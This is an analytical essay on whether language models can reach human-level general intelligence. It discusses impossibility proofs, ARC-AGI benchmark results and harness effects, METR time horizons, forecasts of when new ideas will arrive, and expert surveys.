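The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning and for optimisation. To illustrate the first, suppose an unknown rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight possible three-bit inputs, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Of the 256 possible rules, two fit those answers, and they disagree about the eighth input. Averaged over all the rules, every learning method is therefore right half the time on the input it hasn't seen.

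But the rules people care about are not a random draw from all possible rules. They usually have some pattern, while nearly all rules for 20-bit inputs have no description much shorter than a table of their million or so answers. A method does better than chance if its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the problem. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits photographs. The theorems apply equally to brains, which evidently have useful biases. The survey also lists "free lunch" results, for continuous spaces and for systems that evolve against each other, where some methods outperform others.

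### Proofs that promise too much

Supporters of language models sometimes cite proofs that neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for recurrent networks in 1992, and Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved it for transformers in 2019. Supporters argue that if human thought is a computation, a large enough network can do it.

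These proofs assume unlimited resources. Siegelmann and Sontag store memory in the digits of a single number, so a million bits of memory need a number with at least a million binary digits. Real networks use 16 or fewer per number. The transformer in the 2019 proof also has unlimited precision and can run for any number of steps. Later proofs need much less precision, but a model with a fixed context window and no outside storage still has only finitely many states. A laptop falls short of Turing-completeness for the same reason, so this limit isn't an argument against language models.

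In 2023, Dale Schuurmans of Google connected a trained language model with 540 billion weights to an external memory and, without changing its weights, had it simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The machine had only 15 states and two symbols, so a table with 30 entries could have replaced the model. The intelligence would have to be in the program stored in the memory, which someone would still have to write. The result therefore doesn't show that memory is the only thing language models lack.

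Turing-completeness is common, and even some simple board-like games with fixed rules have it. Proofs of Turing-completeness, like the hand-built constructions for transformers, also don't show that training would find the right weights.

### What a decisive proof would need

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by whether their conclusion is that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a computation. Many of these arguments are about learning, even when they sound broader. LeCun's argument about world models is an example, because a large network could represent a world model but might not learn it from text.

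A proof that supported the limits view would have to concern a particular way of learning. It would have to define an ability precisely, describe the examples from which a model learns it, and show that the data or computation needed is out of reach at the problem sizes that matter, not only as problems grow without limit. It would have to cover written reasoning, tools and memory, since existing systems can use all three to get around limits on a single pass. It also couldn't rule out human learning. If people acquire the ability from ordinary experience, and brains are physical systems that a computer could simulate, then some feasible way of learning it exists. The proof would have to show why language-model training can't match it, even given the biases people inherit.

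Defining the ability may be the hardest part. Nobody has a mathematical description of running a business or doing good research, and a simplified version would be open to the objection Guerzhoy made to D. A proof that the approach must succeed would face the same difficulty. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

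## What became of the tests that were meant to expose a limit?

Since no proof settles the question, both sides cite what models can and can't do. Sceptics have built tests that people find easy and language models fail, and have argued that the failures reveal a missing ability. The best known of these tests is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019.

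### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. A chess program that has played 100 million games may beat a person who has played 1,000, but the person learned more from each game. Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", in the words of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*. In simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

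difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it receives while learning. The numerator is larger when a task differs more from anything the system has encountered. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. In one, green lines cross a black background, and every black area they completely enclose turns yellow. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the tasks need only basic ideas such as counting, connectivity and the persistence of objects, with no language or specialised knowledge. The second version, from 2025, kept this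 format but often combined several rules in one task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what is dangerous and how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs while it played. It wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then others to model the combat rules and the patrols' movements, and checked the programs' predictions against the screen.

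The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = min(1, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model takes, and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

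### How fast the scores rose

The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and on The Decoder. Its figures for the early models are Chollet's, quoted in Willison (2024). The 3% comes from a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and the 24% from ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
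| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Within a $10,000 limit for the run |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, 172 times the computation | 87.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
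| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 for the run |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | $18,817 for the run |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | – |

The first test lasted about five years before a model came close to solving it, the second about 16 months and the third just over five months. ARC Prize doesn't label the harness for the November result, but it lists Astra at 99.95%, which suggests that the top scores come from runs with the provider's own context management.

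A high score on one version of ARC-AGI didn't guarantee a high score on the next. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Either the games in ARC-AGI-3 require something the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 don't, or developers had trained their models specifically for the grid puzzles.

Chollet wrote in February that he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if the large companies targeted it. After Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which gives no new date.

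### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from the same weights. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one-sixth as many output tokens.

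Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, as long as all customers can use them and testers report them clearly. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An experiment with Duke University shows why, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness written by hand for one game scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

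ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface, whereas an adapter score also depends on the software the company has built around its model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain in two months.

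ARC Prize's second reason for the Standard harness is that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing more. This is reasonable if choosing what to remember is part of intelligence. But a person playing the game remembers their own reasoning without having to write it down, so the adapter arguably gives the model something that people already have.

The gap between the two scores is strong evidence that memory within a session affects performance. With better context management, Astra went from failing many levels, or wasting many actions, to an almost perfect score with no change to its weights. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. That setting should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so keeping and summarising the conversation itself presumably helped most.

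However, the games are short, and human testers attempted about nine in 90 minutes. A model can play such a game with a good summary of what has happened so far, while learning a job takes months. The test also doesn't measure whether anything learned in one game helps in the next. The result suggests that memory within a session is an engineering gap, but it provides little evidence about consolidation.

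### Did Astra learn as efficiently as a person?

ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI systems in action efficiency, because a model might solve a game but need far more exploration. But with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Frontier models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the rules.

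The statement that people can solve 100% of the games makes the human standard sound more demanding than it is. Each game was solved by some people, but the typical person did not solve them all perfectly. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which is the score someone would get by finishing every level with 1.44 times as many actions as the second-best player.

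Astra's result doesn't quite satisfy Chollet's definition, because the score counts only actions within the game. Chollet also measures efficiency relative to what the player knew beforehand, and Astra may have trained on similar games. As with learning to drive, which learner is more efficient can depend on which earlier experience we count.

Astra's best run cost about $342 per game on the 55-game semi-private set, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is not evidence that AGI has arrived, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

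### The Illusion of Thinking

Other critics tested reasoning with familiar puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other three puzzles involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

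On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models led at moderate difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models did not have general problem-solving abilities.

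Alex Lawsen replied that same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus listed as a co-author. Lawsen noted that the largest puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. At about ten tokens a move, 15 discs would take some 330,000 tokens, while the limit was 64,000. The models could write a short program that solved the 15-disc puzzle. The river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution under the rules, but Apple had counted the models' failures to solve them as errors.

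Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but its objection about the river puzzles is correct. Its objection about output is only partly right, because accuracy had already collapsed at around eight to ten discs, which take 255 to 1,023 moves and at most about 10,000 tokens. A small, steady error rate would explain much of this fall. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve eight discs in 77% of attempts, ten in 36% and 12 in 2%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a solvable river puzzle that has only three pairs and takes 11 moves, usually going wrong after about four. Neither the output limit nor accumulating errors can explain that failure.

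Later experiments supported parts of both accounts. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests and found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they solved it in stages. But when the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant used a small language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, their software called the model repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead. If each answer were wrong one time in 500 and the errors were independent, a wrong move would win the vote about once in 124 million moves. The whole solution would then succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with almost never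 without voting.

The collapse that Apple observed on this puzzle was therefore a problem that engineering could solve. But Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the algorithm and divided the work into moves for it. Few jobs come already divided this way, and voting doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Time horizons

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to measure this directly. It gives models software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to the model's results. An equivalent form of the curve is

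P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which P is one half. A model with a horizon of five hours doesn't work for five hours. It completes half of the tasks that take people about that long, often much faster.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only as having a horizon of at least 16 hours.

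The problem is a shortage of long tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and to estimate it METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The January version of its suite had only 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate a long way. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, the results can't be used to set an upper limit on its horizon.

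### Half the time or nearly always

Many critics think reliability is the ability that models lack. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, for instance, outside evaluators say that Astra's record scores obscure how reliable it is. A 50% horizon is weak evidence against this criticism because it measures the length of tasks that a model completes only half the time.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Setting P = 0.8 in the formula gives

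t = H × 4^(−1/k)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, k was about 1, so its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. For Opus 4.5, k was only about 0.6, so its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a lower 50% horizon than Opus 4.5 but a slightly higher 80% horizon, 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 had improved most on long tasks but still failed some short ones.

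Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds. This figure depends more on the curve than on the model, because a few faulty tasks or grading errors have a large effect at that level. Many jobs require that reliability, but METR's tasks aren't good enough to measure it.

The 80% horizon has nevertheless lengthened with the same training methods that raised the 50% horizon. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The shortfall in reliability at that level therefore looks like one that engineering can close. No comparable series exists for 99% or 99.9% reliability.

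How easily engineers can close the remaining gap depends on why models fail. If a model fails at random on 20% of attempts and a program can check the result, three attempts raise the success rate to 99.2%. More attempts don't help if the model always fails on the same fifth of the tasks. Without a program to check the result, the model or its user has to recognise the failure. People also make many mistakes, but they often notice when a task is beyond them and ask for help. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 often guessed instead.

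### The argument from track record

Supporters of the engineering view conclude from these tests that critics keep naming things language models can't do, and later models do them. The forum post about o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 treated slow progress on problems that people find easy as strong evidence against AGI arriving very soon. About a year later, models scored above 90% on the test. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that a reader who answered LeCun in November 2026 told him he sounded like people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Mathematics provides further examples, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

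Chollet was right that enlarging pretrained models would not solve ARC. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he cited GPT-4.5, a very large model that scored only about 10%. Scores jumped with o3, a reasoning model, and Chollet immediately called it an important advance. But reasoning models combined known ideas, which favours the engineering view over the limits view.

A benchmark also becomes weaker evidence once developers train for it. A Fast Company article, reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, describes companies' work on ARC-AGI-2 as "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to anticipate every possible task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses a form of overfitting that depends on models' prior knowledge of the test. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning used the number codes for ARC's colours, although the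 prompt never mentioned them.

Narrow methods can also earn points. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for $0.000035 each. o3 scored 3%, but few people would call the program more intelligent than o3.

Training for a test doesn't make the result worthless. ARC-AGI-3's scored games were hidden from developers, so their models had to learn something that carried over to new games. And if companies can train for any ability once they have a test for it, then a large part of the engineering view is right. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet himself said, before any of the gains, that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI.

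A more serious weakness in the argument is selection, because the limits that remain are increasingly those that are hard to test. Developers can repeat a ten-minute game as often as they like, but not a lawsuit or six months of learning a job. Overcoming the easily tested limits is therefore little evidence that models will overcome the rest. Suppose critics had proposed 20 easily tested limits and models had overcome all 20. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the next outcome from past ones, would give a 21/22, or 95%, chance that models will overcome the next limit, but only if it is of the same kind.

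The same fact weakens the critics' case. If nobody has tested an ability properly, its absence from the list of solved benchmarks isn't evidence that models lack it.

### A test that could separate the two views

ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. A job that takes months to learn would be a better test for the dispute about memory and learning. Researchers could invent a company with its own products, customers and rules after developers have finished training their models. Fifty people and several copies of each model would then do the same job for three months. If each person worked 500 hours at $30 an hour, wages would total $750,000, which an AI company could afford.

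The history would have to be many times longer than the context window, and some rules would change along the way. As in Continual Learning Bench, a second set of copies would start afresh each time, in this case every day. Graders who didn't know whether a person or a model had done the work would record serious errors as well as average quality, because one disastrous mistake can outweigh many days of good work.

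Both sides would also have to state their predictions in advance. Supporters of the engineering view should expect each generation of models, using today's memory methods, to learn more of the job and come closer to the people's performance. Supporters of the limits view should expect improvement to stall once the history outgrows the context window, even in later generations. A single failure would be consistent with both views, so researchers would have to repeat the test for several years, with new companies each time.

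Even a clear success could leave the dispute open if the developer kept its methods secret. The engineering view would be right about this ability if the model passed using larger adapters, better notes and more replay, but the limits view would be right if it passed because someone had discovered a different way of learning. The score would be the same in both cases, so the developer would have to disclose how the model's memory worked, at least to independent examiners.

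## If one more idea is needed, how much delay does that imply?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI need not be far off even if the limits view is right and no model will learn a job over several months until somebody discovers a different way of learning. Many people infer that it must be. For the sake of argument, Alexander grants that language models will never be enough, and asks how long the field usually waits for an idea as big as the missing one.

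### Alexander's estimate

Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. He expects AGI to keep the older ones. LeCun accepts deep learning and rejects only language models, so he needs a replacement for the transformer, an idea from 2017. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may take an advance as large as deep learning itself.

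To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose the last advance came a years ago. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between that advance and the next, the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A further wait of more than t years means that this share is below a/(a + t), so

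P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

The chance that the advance comes within t years is therefore t/(a + t). It reaches 25% when t = a/3 and 50% when t = a. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. Alexander points out that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

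The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance comparable to the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander mentions this heavy tail only to explain why the 25th percentile isn't half the median. He calls the rule a useful upper bound because he expects progress to be faster. His argument shows that needing a new idea doesn't guarantee a long delay, but the formula leaves one quite possible.

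### Which clock to use

The result depends almost entirely on the choice of *a*. The table applies the formula to four starting points. The last is the 1989 description of catastrophic forgetting, an obstacle to continual learning.

| Starting point | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
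| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Description of catastrophic forgetting | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 111 years |

The last row comes closer to the question in dispute than the first three, which estimate when the next big advance of any kind will arrive. That advance might be something that doesn't address the memory problem, such as a better way to generate video.

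Another way to estimate the delay is to count advances instead of measuring the time since the last one. Alexander's list has five more advances in the roughly 70 years after the 1950s, or one every 14 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another reaches 25% after four years and 50% after ten. Without the two most recent entries, which are smaller than the transformer, the rate is one every 23 years, and the chance reaches 25% after about seven years and 50% after about 16.

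In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 25% chance of the next advance by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. The next advance on the list came in 2010, 25 years after the 50% date. The rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but a forecaster who relied on it would have been poorly prepared for what happened.

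Alexander could reply that far fewer people worked on neural networks then. He argues that easy ideas run out while the number of researchers grows, that the two effects usually cancel, and that AI has recently grown much faster than most fields. To see how much this could matter, suppose the number of researchers doubles every five years. Then about half of all the work on forgetting was done in the last five years, and the next five will add as much as has been done so far. If each year of one researcher's work is equally likely to produce the answer, the 50% point falls from 37 years to five, and the 25% point falls to about two. However, this counts everyone in the field, most of whom are improving existing models.

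### One idea or several

Alexander's numbers also assume that one idea is enough. Suppose AGI needs two separate ideas, each as large as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within t years is

(t/(9 + t))²

If two ideas are needed, the probability reaches 25% after nine years instead of three, and 50% after about 22 years instead of nine. A third idea would lengthen the wait further. But several apparent gaps may share one cause. Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models' need for so much data may be related to the difficulty of teaching them without automatic scoring. If so, a single discovery could help with both.

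### From an idea to a working system

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks a new idea would spread faster because companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Reasoning models are evidence for his view. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later.

Reasoning models suited existing hardware, though, and another idea might not. Neuralese has been public since 2024, but its slow training is still a reason not to use it in large models. A method that gave every user different weights would also need new ways of serving and testing models.

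The first version of a new idea may also work poorly. One reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined an assistant that learns continuously but 100 times more slowly than a person. An employer who would show a person a task five or ten times would have to show it to this assistant 500 to 1,000 times. Building such a system would settle whether an assistant can learn continuously long before employers wanted to use one.

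Researchers also have to recognise the right idea among many wrong ones. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that the original transformer experiments never used more than 64 chips, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Trying a new idea should therefore take little computing power. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had confirmed its value at increasing scales, and asked how a company with 50 ideas would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company, which had raised $3 billion, had enough computing power to convince itself and others.

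### The "age of research"

Sutskever claims more broadly that the age of scaling is over and AI has returned to an age of research like that of 2012 to 2020. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He said models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he thinks the cause is a missing principle of machine learning. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, even though evolution can't have prepared them for either, as it might have for seeing and walking. He said he had opinions about the principle but couldn't discuss them.

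If he is right, nobody can schedule the discovery. Companies like scaling because they know roughly what they will get for their money. They have no such assurance with research, and even a failed experiment can be hard to interpret. Sutskever pointed out that a good idea with a bug in the code can look just like a bad idea, so researchers have to decide whether to keep debugging or give up.

Sutskever and Alexander disagree about how many alternatives to scaling already exist. Alexander expects companies to keep scaling for as long as it works, then spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have if it stops. Sutskever thinks that scaling led everyone to do the same work and left "more companies than ideas". Both could be partly right, since AMI Labs and Oak Lab are already pursuing alternatives, but a few months would be enough only if one of the existing proposals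 were nearly ready.

Other readers of Astral Codex Ten compared AI to nuclear fusion, which people have been hoping for for decades. One argued that AI is different because benchmarks and commercial use show steady progress. That progress is a good reason to expect present methods to keep improving, but it's weaker evidence about when a missing idea will be found, because scores can rise for years without anyone getting closer to it.

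Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in five to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. His range starts at about the same time as Alexander's 25th percentiles of 2029 and 2031. Sutskever has a commercial reason to say that the field needs new ideas, because his company pitches new ideas to investors, but he still doesn't conclude that AGI is generations away.

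### What the surveys asked

The most quoted survey on this question is in the presidential panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) presented this as majority support for LeCun's view of language models.

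The question covers all current approaches, not just language models, and asks about scaling them without mentioning additions. Kokotajlo expects AGI soon, but his scenario adds recurrence and memory along the way, so he could consistently have answered "unlikely". LeCun could have given the same answer because he thinks token prediction is a mistake. The 76% therefore includes an unknown number of people who hold the engineering view.

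The sample was also limited. The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and they chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI. The survey also predates nearly all the results of 2026. The report's own chapter on robots and other embodied systems says that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for human-level agents and that no intrinsic obstacle is apparent so far.

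In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question: whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. AGI built by any method counts, including one that nobody has thought of. The median answer was an 80% chance of agreement by then. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Half of 80% is 40%, so these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by around 2050. The institute's demanding definition of AGI also makes the forecast dates later.

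The two surveys are compatible. A researcher could doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI by mid-century, because 25 years leaves time for several new ideas. But neither survey asked whether scaling plus recurrence and memory would be enough. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also says that benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert substantially underestimates progress.

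### Forecasts from Google DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives an earlier date for a lower standard. He sees a 50 percent chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. To confirm minimal AGI, he would have teams with full access to the system search for weaknesses for months, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

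According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg was still "comfortable" in September 2026 with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Inc. Russia reports that he raised the figure to 65% after November's results in mathematics and physics. It writes only "AGI" but presumably means the same forecast. The odds rose modestly, from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. This treats the results as nearly twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. Inc. Russia adds that many of the results had not yet passed independent checks.

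Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, has changed his forecast more. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among unsolved problems. So he apparently shares Alexander's view that important problems can remain unsolved when AGI is only a few years away. He has also admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

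### Could language models find the missing idea?

Alexander expects progress to speed up once AI systems contribute to the research. If they contribute enough, language models might discover their own replacement, and the delay could be short even if the limits view is correct.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026).

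Automating even a large share of the work may speed up research only a little. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, Claude would have to do 90% of the work instantly. This calculation assumes that the percentages in Anthropic's ratings are shares of time, which they may not be.

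In November, Anthropic amended its IPO filing. In the new version, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Such filings warn investors about what could happen, so the statement doesn't report measured progress.

Public measurements don't yet show a sustained acceleration. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is close to the trend of 14 since September 2024. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds that scores on OpenAI's real research tasks have been flat. These figures can't rule out a recent acceleration, because Claude's share rose mostly after February and better research takes time to produce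 better models.

Many copies of a model may also be less useful than you would expect from their number. Sutskever expected diminishing returns even from copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. He believes language models resemble each other because companies pretrain them on much the same data. If 10,000 copies have the same blind spot, they may all miss the same idea.

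The November results show that models can help experts find unexpected approaches. They include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a proposal that the physicist Nathaniel Craig developed using Astra. It offers a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time, a problem more than 50 years old. Craig says the proposal needs further work before anyone can use it. VentureBeat notes that people still choose the agenda and supply the initial strategies in such projects. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Google's models were also producing proofs by late November.

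Machine learning research is easier to automate than physics research because a model can write a new training method, run it and measure the result. Testing whether a method reduces forgetting in a small network takes hours. A method for learning a job over months is much harder to score, and an idea that works on a small network may fail on a large one. Models could search quickly for improvements that show up in short experiments, but they would need human judgement, or a much better test, to recognise an idea whose benefit appears only after months of use.
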